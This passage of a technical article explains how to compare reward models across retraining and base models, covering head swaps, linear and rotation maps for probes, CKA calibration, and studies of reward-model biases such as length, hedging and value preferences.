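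A small change in the head's direction during training can still matter to the score if it is along a direction in which good and bad responses already differ. To check whether it mattered, the developer can apply the starting head to the finished model's hidden states. If the starting head ranks responses almost as well as the final one, the backbone has adapted to the head, and the direction of w is mostly determined by the seed. This check requires saving the starting head or recreating it from the seed.

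### Testing for a shared basis

All the tests need the hidden states of both versions for the same responses, which takes one pass through each backbone. As before, the developer first subtracts each prompt's mean hidden state.

The quickest test for a shared basis is to correlate each raw coordinate's values in A with its values in B across the responses, then compare the result with the correlation between randomly chosen coordinates. If the versions share a basis, matching coordinates should correlate far more strongly than random pairs. Looking at coordinates one at a time also prevents a few with huge values from dominating the result.

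A stricter test compares the identity map, which uses A's hidden states unchanged, with a rotation fitted from A to B on half of the prompts. On the other half, it counts how often each map puts a response's hidden state nearest to that of the same response in B. If the identity map does nearly as well as the rotation, the two versions share most of their coordinates. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the identity map succeeded for 0.2% of responses and the rotation for 88.7%, so the models failed this test. Held-out prompts are essential because, as Yao and colleagues note, an unrestricted linear map can match any two sets of hidden states if there are no more texts than coordinates.

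Neither test examines the particular direction that matters for the reward. One direction out of 4,096 has little effect on overall similarity, so two versions with separate random heads could pass both. Swapping the heads closes this gap. With the centred hidden states of A and B in the rows of H_A and H_B, the calculation is:

```
a      = H_A @ w_A     # A's own scores
b      = H_B @ w_B     # B's own scores
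a_swap = H_B @ w_A     # A's head on B's backbone
b_swap = H_A @ w_B     # B's head on A's backbone

corr(a, b), corr(a, a_swap), corr(b, b_swap)
```

If A's head and B's head each give nearly the same scores on either backbone, the developer can treat them as taking the same hidden states as input. The next table gives the expected results in some idealised cases.

| Relation between A and B | Plain cosine of the heads | Correlation of A's and B's scores | Identity map | A's head on B's backbone, correlation with A's scores |
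|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same frozen backbone, different heads | any value | any value | succeeds | 1 |
| B is a randomly rotated copy of A | near 0 | 1 | fails | near 0 |
| Same checkpoint, separate random heads that barely move | near 0 | high | mostly succeeds | low |
| Same checkpoint and starting head, reversed labels | near 1 | near −1 | mostly succeeds | near −1 |

The last row shows why the developer should compare A's swapped scores with A's own scores and not with B's. The two heads in that row are almost the same vector, so they would agree almost perfectly on B's backbone.

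A low correlation after swapping is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even unrelated directions give correlated scores if the hidden states vary in only a few dimensions. Repeating the swap with a few hundred different random rotations of B's hidden states shows what correlations to expect without a shared basis.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar swap between language models, taking the hidden state for one country's name from an English model and inserting it into another language's model in place of the hidden state for a different country's name. They counted a swap as successful if the capital of the inserted country became more probable. Across five languages, rotated hidden states succeeded in 66 to 85% of cases, compared with 76 to 98% for hidden states from the receiving model itself. Unrotated hidden states did worse than the 50% expected by chance. A mismatched basis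 can therefore give misleading results, not just noisy ones, and the same could happen with a swapped reward head.

If the versions pass, the developer can use the covariance-weighted cosine, with the covariance from either backbone, and can split the difference between the two versions' centred scores into two parts:

$$a - b = (w_A - w_B)\cdot\frac{h_A+h_B}{2} \;+\; \frac{w_A+w_B}{2}\cdot(h_A-h_B)$$

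Here h_A and h_B are the centred hidden states of models A and B for the same response. The first part comes from the heads and the second from the backbones. The equation holds whenever the widths match, but rotating one model would change both parts, so the split is only informative for versions that share a basis. If most of the variance is in the second part, even a correctly weighted cosine between the heads will miss most of what changed.

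## How can a reward direction be carried from one model to another?

Two reward models without a shared basis may still represent much the same things in different coordinates. If so, a developer can run the same texts through both models, use the hidden states to estimate a map between them, and apply that map to carry a direction from one model to the other. This works even if the hidden states have different numbers of dimensions. Researchers have mostly used such maps to reuse probes and steering vectors across ordinary language models. Mapping a reward head this way is a poor way to measure agreement between reward models, but it can help locate a disagreement.

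### Fitting the map

The developer runs the same responses through both backbones and subtracts each prompt's mean hidden state, as before. The aim is a matrix M for which h_B ≈ M h_A. Ordinary least squares picks the matrix with the smallest total squared error:

$$M_{A\to B} = \arg\min_M \sum \lVert h_B - M h_A \rVert^2 = \Sigma_{BA}\,\Sigma_{AA}^{-1}$$

Here Σ_BA holds the covariances between B's coordinates and A's, and Σ_AA those among A's own coordinates.

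For two models with 4,096 coordinates each, M has 16.8 million entries, so it can easily fit noise. Ridge regression adds α times the sum of the squared entries to the error, which keeps the entries small. The developer chooses the α whose map best predicts hidden states for held-out texts.

Orthogonal Procrustes is stricter and allows only a rotation, possibly with a reflection. It takes the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance, Σ_BA = USVᵀ, and drops the stretching factors in S:

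$$Q = U V^\top$$

If the widths differ, Q either places the smaller space inside the larger one or discards some directions of the larger one.

The map from B to A has to be fitted separately. The map from A to B has no inverse when the widths differ, and even in one dimension, its inverse differs from the fitted map from B to A. For example, if two standardised coordinates correlate at 0.8, the best linear prediction of either one is 0.8 times the other, whereas inverting the map from A to B would multiply by 1.25.

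### Displacements go forward, heads go back

A displacement δ, such as a steering vector, moves A's hidden state from h_A to h_A + δ. The mapped state in B then moves by

$$M_{A\to B}(h_A+\delta) - M_{A\to B}\,h_A = M_{A\to B}\,\delta$$

so a displacement goes through the forward map. A head or probe is different, because it has to read B's hidden states. To apply A's head to them, one first translates them into A's coordinates:

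$$w_A\cdot h_A \approx w_A\cdot\big(M_{B\to A}\,h_B\big) = \big(M_{B\to A}^\top w_A\big)\cdot h_B$$

The carried head is therefore the transpose of the *reverse* map times w_A. Any constant in the map only shifts the scores.

Suppose B is a copy of A, except that the first coordinate of its hidden states is 10 times as large. The forward map from A to B is diag(10, 1), and the reverse map is diag(0.1, 1). A response with hidden state h = (1, 2) in A has hidden state (10, 2) in B. The transpose of the reverse map takes the head w = (3, 4) to (0.3, 4), which keeps w·h at 11. Applying the forward map to the head instead gives (30, 4) and changes w·h to 308. This mistake would be harmless if the map were a pure rotation, because both methods would give the same head.

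Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used both rules to move sparse autoencoders between language models of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into many features, each with one direction that detects it and another that writes it back. Chen and colleagues sent the detecting directions through the reverse map and the writing directions through the forward map. They fitted the two maps together, with a penalty that made them nearly undo each other.

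A linear map can't add information that the source model lacks, and their experiments also show this limit. When they started processing a text in GPT-2 small and finished in GPT-2 medium, the prediction loss was 3.08, close to the small model's own 3.07 and well above the medium model's 2.77.

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a least-squares map between two models' output vectors for 100,000 tokens, which requires no shared texts. They applied the map directly to steering vectors, for example to transfer them from smaller Llama 3 models to the 8B one. Output vectors, like reward heads, produce scores by a dot product with the hidden state. A steering vector is a displacement of the hidden state, so strictly it should go through the map's inverse transpose. The method worked anyway, which would make sense if the models'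 hidden spaces are roughly related by a rotation, because a rotation equals its own inverse transpose.

### How much survives the move

Sadeghi and Becker, who compared probing and steering within one model, also tested both rules between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They read the hidden state at the last token, slightly before the middle of each model. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, separate from the texts about truthfulness and sentiment used for testing. With six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, they had twelve comparisons.

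The researchers measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. A carried probe kept 81 to 91% of the receiving model's own above-chance performance. A carried mean difference kept 44 to 93% of the receiving model's own steering effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The table shows the shares for truthfulness, including when the researchers deliberately used the wrong rule.

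| From → to | Probe, correct rule | Probe, wrong rule | Probe, rotation | Steering, correct rule | Steering, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
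| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

Using the wrong rule makes probes transferred into Gemma, and steering vectors transferred out of it, nearly useless. The wrong rule does less damage between Llama and Qwen, so a developer who tested only that pair might not notice the error.

The gap between probing and steering is less certain than it looks, because AUROC can understate how much a probe loses when it is carried over. The receiving models' own probes have AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. That close to the maximum, a probe can lose a third of its separation between the classes and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. The carried probes kept 65 to 79% of the separation, and by that measure they beat steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The 12 comparisons also share three models, so they aren't independent.

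On the concept texts, the maps predicted only 13 to 47% of the variance in the hidden states, yet the probes still worked. A map's overall quality is an average over all directions, so it is a poor guide to how well the map carries a single direction, such as a reward head. The sentiment mean differences carried into Gemma from the other two models had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but they still steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as its own did. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference apparently lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so the plain cosine can mislead even after a correct translation.

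### Is a rotation enough?

In the table, the rotation carried probes about as well as the ridge map did, except for sentiment probes moving into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76% with the rotation and 86% and 91% with the ridge map.

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference, in favour of the rotation. Their "atlas" is a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features, each described in words. They used 500,000 texts to fit maps between the atlas and other language models. One test used 454 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose meanings were known. For each neuron, they looked up its concept in the atlas, mapped the concept into Llama and ranked all the neurons in the layer by similarity to it. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right neuron always comes first, was 0.97 with the rotation, 0.03 with linear regression and 0.015 by chance.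 The rotation also steered better. When several layers were steered at once, it achieved 85% of the possible increase in text about the chosen concept, compared with 7% for regression and 2% for random directions.

I would be careful about reading this as a verdict against linear maps.

The regression's retrieval was good with 10,000 training texts but got much worse with more. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because more data should reduce overfitting. Sadeghi and Becker's ridge maps didn't have this problem. The result is good evidence that a rotation can be enough, but it only weakly supports the claim that a more flexible map has to fail.

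*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) is the study closest to the case of reward heads. A language model's output layer has a vector u for every word, and u·h determines how likely the word is, just as w·h determines a reward. Murphy and Brostow mapped each u back to an earlier layer as Jᵀu, where J is the average derivative of the final hidden state with respect to the hidden state at that layer. Jᵀu is the direction at that layer that most promotes the word. They fitted a rotation between two models' vectors for 6,000 words, then used it to carry the vectors for 300 other words from one model to the other and steered with them.

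Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and "carburetor" less so. Murphy and Brostow therefore compared the carried vector's side effects on 2,499 other words with those of the receiving model's own vector. Over 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, the rotation gave a rank correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. This was 92% of the correlation achieved by the best linear map, ridge regression, which reached 0.85 and 0.78. Most of the gap came from differences in scale between axes. A map that evens out the variances in A, rotates, and then restores B's variances reached 0.84 and 0.77.

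A rotation can perform nearly as well as the best linear map even when both perform poorly. Between language models and image classifiers trained without any text, the rotation achieved about 85% of what ridge regression did, but only 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

It isn't clear why a rotation works so well. Normalisation restricts how one model can be rewritten without changing its outputs, but it doesn't imply that two separately trained models differ by a rotation. Two sets of vectors differ by a rotation exactly when the dot products within one set equal the corresponding dot products within the other. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models learn similar relations between concepts because they learn from the same world, but leave testing this to later work.

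### What a carried reward head measures

None of these studies carried a reward head from one model to another. A developer who did could compute the covariance-weighted cosine between A's carried head and B's own head. The derivation below, which doesn't come from any of the papers above, shows what this cosine measures. It is not the across-model comparison that the plain cosine couldn't provide, though it looks like one.

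Let a and b be the centred scores of A and B. With ordinary least squares, the reverse map is Σ_AB Σ_BB⁻¹, so the carried head is

$$M_{B\to A}^\top w_A = \Sigma_{BB}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{BA}\,w_A = \Sigma_{BB}^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h_B,\,a)$$

The right-hand side is the formula for regressing the score a directly on B's hidden states. The carried head therefore gives the best linear prediction of A's score from h_B, and the developer can get it by fitting one regression with 4,096 coefficients instead of a map with 16.8 million. The regression needs only scores from A, so A can also have a nonlinear head or be a generative judge.

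Write â for the predicted score, and R² for the share of A's score variance that it accounts for. The error a − â is uncorrelated with every coordinate of h_B, and so with b, which is a weighted sum of those coordinates. Hence â has the same covariance with b as a does, but its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √R². The correlation between the carried head's scores and B's scores is

$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat a, b) = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(a,b)}{\sqrt{R^2}}$$

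With a score correlation of 0.80 and R² = 0.81, this gives 0.80/0.90 = 0.89. The carried head appears to agree with B better than A does because the translation has removed the part of A's score that B's hidden states can't predict. If B's hidden states predict only a quarter of A's score variance and the two models' scores correlate at 0.5, the carried head has a correlation of 1 with B's head.

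A high similarity value for a carried head therefore means little without R². Together, the two values determine the plain score correlation, which can be computed without a map.

The regression is useful for a different purpose. It splits the variance of A's score into three parts, and the split doesn't require a shared basis:

| Part of A's score variance | Share | In the example |
|---|---|---|
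| B's score accounts for it | ρ² | 64% |
| B's hidden states predict it, but B's score doesn't | R² − ρ² | 17% |
| B's hidden states don't predict it linearly | 1 − R² | 19% |

The 17% is a difference between the heads, in the sense that a new head on B's existing backbone could reproduce it. The 19% is a difference between the backbones, at least for linear heads. Retraining noise adds to both figures, so the developer should compute the same split for A and its rerun A′.

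The developer can find out what the parts consist of by computing two more numbers for every response. The first is â minus its best prediction from b, which represents the part of A's reward that a head on B's backbone could reproduce but B's own head doesn't. The second is the error a − â. Regressing each number on length, formatting and refusals, as with the residuals earlier, shows which features belong to which part. If only the first number depends on length, B still represents length much as A does but rewards it differently.

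This takes more data than the score correlation. The earlier budget of 4,000 responses gives fewer independent comparisons than the regression has coefficients, so the fit would reproduce a perfectly. Even with 40,000 comparisons, the R² for an unrelated score would average about 0.10 on the fitting data. The developer should therefore use ridge regression and report R² on held-out prompts. The identity then holds only approximately. With a rotation, or a map fitted on neutral texts, it can fail badly, and the carried head can also make two models look less similar than they are.

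### Comparing representations without a map

Some measures compare two sets of hidden states without translating either. The most common is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which goes back to *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Put the centred hidden states of n responses in the rows of H_A and H_B, and compute all the dot products between responses within each model:

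$$K_A = H_A H_A^\top, \qquad K_B = H_B H_B^\top$$

Both tables are n by n, whatever the widths of the models. CKA is the cosine between them, treating each table as one long vector:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_A[i,j]\,K_B[i,j]}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_A[i,j]^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_B[i,j]^2}}$$

Rotating a model leaves its dot products unchanged, so CKA is 1 for a model and its rotated copy.

CKA compares only hidden states, not heads, so two reward models with the same backbone and the heads w and −w have a CKA of 1 even though their preferences are opposite. The other measures in this part that use only hidden states can't distinguish these models either.

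Even with sensible heads, CKA can be high when the scores are uncorrelated and low when they are identical, because it weights each feature by the square of its variance. Suppose both models represent a feature with variance 100 that neither head uses. A's head uses a second feature with variance 1, B's head uses a different one with variance 1, and all the features are uncorrelated. CKA is then 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, but the correlation between the scores is 0. Now suppose both heads use the same feature with variance 1, and each model has its own unused feature with variance 100. CKA is 0.0001, but the scores are identical. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that models computing exactly the same function can have a CKA arbitrarily close to 0.

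*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) explains that CKA corresponds to the agreement between two models' best linear readouts for a randomly chosen task, averaged over a range of such tasks. A reward is only one task, so this average is weak evidence of how well the two models' readouts for that reward agree.

Canonical correlation analysis finds one direction in each model such that the readings along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs whose readings are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It ignores variance, so a low-variance feature counts as much as a high-variance one. For reward models, the first canonical correlation is an upper limit on how strongly any two linear heads on these backbones could correlate, and the actual heads may be far below it.

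Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of a response's k nearest neighbours that are the same in A and B, averaged over responses. It ignores how far away the neighbours are. It also doesn't show which of two neighbouring responses is better, and a reward model often has to rank such pairs.

Relative representations describe each response by its similarity to a fixed set of other responses, the anchors. If both models use the same anchors, their lists of similarities are comparable, so a head trained on one model's lists can read the other's. The usual similarity is the cosine, which discards the length of the hidden state and changes if all the states shift. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replaced it with

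$$(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)$$

where a is an anchor, μ the mean hidden state and Σ the covariance. This is the inverse-covariance product for displacements from the earlier table, and no invertible linear change of coordinates affects it. In one test, a classifier for product reviews learned from an English model's relative representations and then read those of a French model. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.0. With cosines and random anchors it was 68.6, and a classifier trained on the French model's own hidden states reached 93.8. Svendsen and colleagues also learned the anchors instead of drawing them at random, so the new similarity deserves only part of the credit.

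### What these measures show for unrelated models

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites work showing that CKA drifts towards its maximum when there are few samples and many dimensions. The size of the effect is easy to estimate. For two unrelated sets of normally distributed hidden states with the same effective dimension d_eff, CKA is roughly

$$\frac{d_{\text{eff}}}{n + d_{\text{eff}}}$$

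If all 4,096 coordinates varied equally and independently, 500 responses would give a CKA of 0.89 even for unrelated models. With 50 effective dimensions, it would be 0.09. The number of responses needed can therefore differ greatly from one pair of models to another.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derive the same dependence on width and sample size, and show that nearest-neighbour overlap is much less affected. Its chance level for k neighbours among n texts is k/(n − 1) whatever the width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 texts. They also warn against comparing every pair of layers across two models and reporting the best match. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 layer pairs, so the highest score will be high partly by chance.

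Their correction works for any of these measures. Shuffle the texts of one model so that the rows no longer correspond, recompute the measure, and repeat this, say, 200 times. If τ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

When the reported figure is the best match over all layers, each shuffle has to apply to all layers at once, and its score must also be the best match over them.

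Calibration changed the well-known finding that language models and vision models become more alike as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, Gröger and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable models are more similar in which items they place close together, but there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

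For reward models, the shuffling should stay within each prompt, because responses to the same prompt aren't independent. Gröger and colleagues require such restricted shuffles for grouped data. Two versions of one reward model should easily beat chance, so these measures also need a retraining baseline.

### Comparing how the score builds up

Nadaf compared Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 with ArmoRM using a method that also needs no common basis. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so one can apply a model's own reward direction after every layer and record the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. This gives one curve per model, and the curves can be compared because they consist of scores. The correlations between the two models' curves were 0.846 for helpfulness, 0.807 for safety and 0.844 for correctness.

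Each figure comes from a single pair of responses, and Nadaf presents them as a motivation for further study, not as a general result. The larger problem is that any two curves that start near zero and end high will correlate. Suppose one model's gap grows in proportion to depth x and the other's in proportion to x⁵. The first gap reaches half its final value halfway through the model and the second only at 87% of the depth, but the curves still have a correlation of 0.82.

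The real case is similar. Over about 200 pairs for each of the three qualities, the gap reached half its final value at an average of 90 or 91% of the depth in Skywork and 64 to 78% in ArmoRM. The correlations do not show this difference between the models.

A simple control would correlate Skywork's curve for one pair of responses with ArmoRM's curve for a different pair. If the result is also around 0.8, the original correlations reflect only the common shape of such curves. Subtracting each model's average curve would remove most of that shape, and correlating what remains would show whether the preference for a particular response builds up at similar depths in the two models.

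## How similar are real reward models, and what makes them differ?

The easiest way to compare released reward models is by their scores, because this requires no map between backbones. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* tested ten open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary (about 256,000 tokens for Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for Llama 3) as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because all the answers share one prompt, prompt offsets can't distort the comparison.

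### Every possible one-token answer

The ten models' scores are on very different scales. Their mean scores on the tokens they share range from −30.4 to 16.6. The variance is 12.0 for one Skywork model and below 0.001 for ArmoRM, so their standard deviations differ by a factor of more than 100.

Kendall's τ, which does not depend on the units of the scores, was positive for every pair of models but varied widely. The models also scored more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors pick which of two items they rank higher. τ between models averaged 0.55 on these items, so two models ordered about 22% of pairs differently. τ between a model and the website's visitors averaged 0.29. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for another, and "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for ArmoRM.

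The 22% disagreement isn't really comparable to the 15 to 19% that retraining alone produced in the small *Poolwise* models, because a list this varied must contain many easy pairs, whereas several responses from one policy are often nearly equally good.

Base model, developer, size and leaderboard rank each predicted which models agreed. In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the models rank tokens (R² = 0.27). When the original study combined several factors in one regression, the best fit used base model and leaderboard rank and explained 80% of the variance, mostly through rank. In that regression, sharing a base model raised τ by only about 0.05.

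I would not read much into that split, because neighbours on the leaderboard mostly share a base model. The three highest-ranked models in the sample all use Gemma 2 27B, and the next three all use Llama 3.1 8B. There are also only 45 pairs among the ten models, and each model appears in nine of them.

### The same preference data on different base models

The ten models differ in training data and developer as well as base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found a difference among released reward models, then trained their own to isolate the effect of the base model.

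They used word lists from psychology for two broad kinds of value, agency (freedom, success, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship). The ten released models scored these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models for "best" prompts, and communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. The pattern reversed for "worst" prompts, as it should if the scores reflect values. The effect was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

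The same test gave less clear results for other moral vocabulary. Words about authority ranked higher in the Llama-based models whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. This looks more like a general tendency to score such words highly than like a value.

The agency and communion difference exists before any preference training. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models themselves give to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Solving the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty for the score gives

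$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

which is the reward that would turn model π₁ into model π₂. The raw ratio is dominated by junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. For the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom". The lowest was a formatting mark, followed by "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of a Llama 3 and a Gemma 2 model that they tried.

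The controlled experiment used reward models trained from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and data. On Skywork's 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps and then persisted. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, more data helped, but it took about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap.

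That number doesn't apply to other base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and the gap between it and the Llama model was still there after 106,000 pairs. Two released models from another developer, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's biases.

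This is good evidence that a new base model can change what a reward model rewards even if the preference data stay the same, but weaker evidence about how much the change matters. The training runs used fixed seeds, so we can't tell how much the gap would vary between reruns. Policies also rarely answer in one word, and in a response of several hundred words, correctness, length and tone could easily outweigh a preference for "freedom" over "love". The earlier study did search for high-scoring answers of two and three tokens, but with only one of its models, so we can't tell from the search whether the differences between models persist in longer text.

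### Which biases recur

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on longer answers. Three come from Skywork's V2 series and share a training pipeline but not a base model. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has the same base model as one of the Skywork models, Llama 3.1 8B, but was trained on different data. The fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa.

For the length test, the researchers checked how often each model scored a correct answer to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one, then repeated the test with a version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. A similar test on four question sets used correct answers that began with an expression of doubt. The researchers also added a user's wrong suggestion to questions the reward model could otherwise answer, and recorded how often it then scored the suggested answer highest.

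| Reward model | Accuracy change, long correct answer | Accuracy change, hedged correct answer | Sides with the user's wrong suggestion | Correlation of score and length, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 points | −27.1 points | 31% | 0.27 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | 24% | 0.30 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | 43% | 0.47 |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | 58% | 0.37 |
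| DeBERTa | +34.2 | −9.4 | 63% | 0.61 |

All five models penalise hedging, even when the hedged answer is right, and all of them fairly often side with users who are wrong. The length bias reverses between the DeBERTa model and the four newer ones. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answers were short but chose the long correct ones 84% of the time, while the newer models lost accuracy when the correct answer got longer. The researchers attribute this loss to overcorrection, since the newer models' training data had been curated to remove a preference for length. Position bias also reverses. When a question listed its options, the DeBERTa model did best if the correct one came last, and the newer models generally did better if it came first.

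In the last column, longer RewardBench 2 responses tend to get higher scores from every model, even those that penalise long mathematics answers in the first column. These correlations pool all the prompts, so they mix the effect of length with differences between prompts and with the tendency of better answers to be longer. Across 64 responses to each of 512 prompts, the within-prompt correlation between score and length averaged only 0.10 in absolute value. A comparison of two versions' length bias should therefore hold both the prompt and correctness fixed.

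On two of these biases, the models with a shared base differ more than those with a shared pipeline. The two Llama models are 17.5 points apart on length and 27 points apart on wrong suggestions, while the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, which have different bases, are 6.4 and 7 points apart. The results on agency and communion might lead one to expect the opposite. A plausible reason is that preference data contain plenty of evidence about length and about agreeing with users, but very little about whether freedom is better than love, so the base model's tendencies survive mainly on questions the data don't cover. With so few models, this is only a guess. The figures for wrong suggestions also come from somewhat different questions for each model, because each was tested only on questions it could already answer correctly.

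### What a change of objective does

Developers also change what a reward model is supposed to reward. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The models trained for both often performed worse than the specialised ones, which suggests that the two objectives interfere with each other.

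Some of this conflict is already in the labels. *Helpful or Safe?* examines UltraFeedback, which has separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. A widely used version of the dataset reduces these ratings to one chosen and one rejected response. If the more helpful response is less safe, the label has to favour either helpfulness or safety.

Two versions trained on different mixtures of such data may agree on almost all prompts but disagree sharply where the objectives conflict. An overall correlation can hide this disagreement. Suppose the conflict affects 5% of prompts, and the new version reverses the old one's preferences on those prompts but gives identical centred scores on the rest. If scores have the same spread on every prompt, the within-prompt correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, slightly above the 0.88 expected from retraining a small model.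 A developer who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that nothing had changed. Computing the correlation separately for safety prompts would reveal the reversal.

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked inside the models for neurons (individual units of a layer) associated with each objective. These neurons causally promoted the behaviour that matched their objective and often suppressed the other. A substantial fraction of neurons were associated with both objectives. These shared neurons had a disproportionate influence on the models' behaviour and encoded the two objectives in incompatible ways. If this holds generally, retraining a reward model for more safety is likely to disturb how it judges helpfulness too, because both depend on the shared neurons.

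The basis problem is milder when comparing neurons across models. A developer can renumber a layer's neurons without changing the model's output, but usually can't rotate them, because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately. Matching neurons by number therefore makes sense only for models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.

### Equal accuracy doesn't mean agreement

Two models that are each right on 90% of the same pairs may disagree on none of those pairs or on as many as 20%. In general, if the accuracies are p and q, the share of pairs on which the models disagree lies between

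$$|p-q| \quad\text{and}\quad \min(p+q,\; 2-p-q)$$

If their errors were independent, two models with 90% accuracy would disagree on 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 18% of pairs, close to the maximum of 20%. Reward models with similar training data probably share many errors, so they should disagree less than this, but we can't calculate how much less from their accuracies alone. The equally accurate T5 models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on 22% of ordinary pairs.

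An average over several domains hides even more. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same checkpoint, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on two different preference datasets. The best model for each dataset averaged 63.5 and 66.7 across the six domains of RewardBench 2, but the two models differed much more in some domains. In Focus, where the wrong responses answer a slightly different question from the one asked, they scored 71.3 and 93.7. In factuality the order was reversed, at 74.3 and 62.9. So for at least 22% of the Focus prompts and 11% of the factuality prompts, one model must pick the right response when the other doesn't.

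Benchmark pairs also differ from the pairs that matter in training. A good benchmark needs responses that are clearly right or wrong, but a policy's own samples are often all on topic and roughly equally correct. Two reward models that both reject off-topic answers may rank these samples quite differently, so even a direct count of disagreements on benchmark pairs is likely to underestimate how often the models disagree in training.

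### Benchmark scores and the policies that result

Accuracy does predict some things well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on seven tasks, such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, and the models' average results correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. Those scores covered a wide range, which tends to raise a correlation, so this result is weaker evidence about two versions only a point or two apart.

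The relationship is much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table groups the reward models by where they came from. Its last two columns use different sets of tasks, so their numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 selection | Policy after reinforcement learning |
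|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from Tulu 3 checkpoints, with training prompts like the policy's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from Tulu 3 SFT, trained only on Skywork data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three low-scoring ones from Tulu 3 SFT | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

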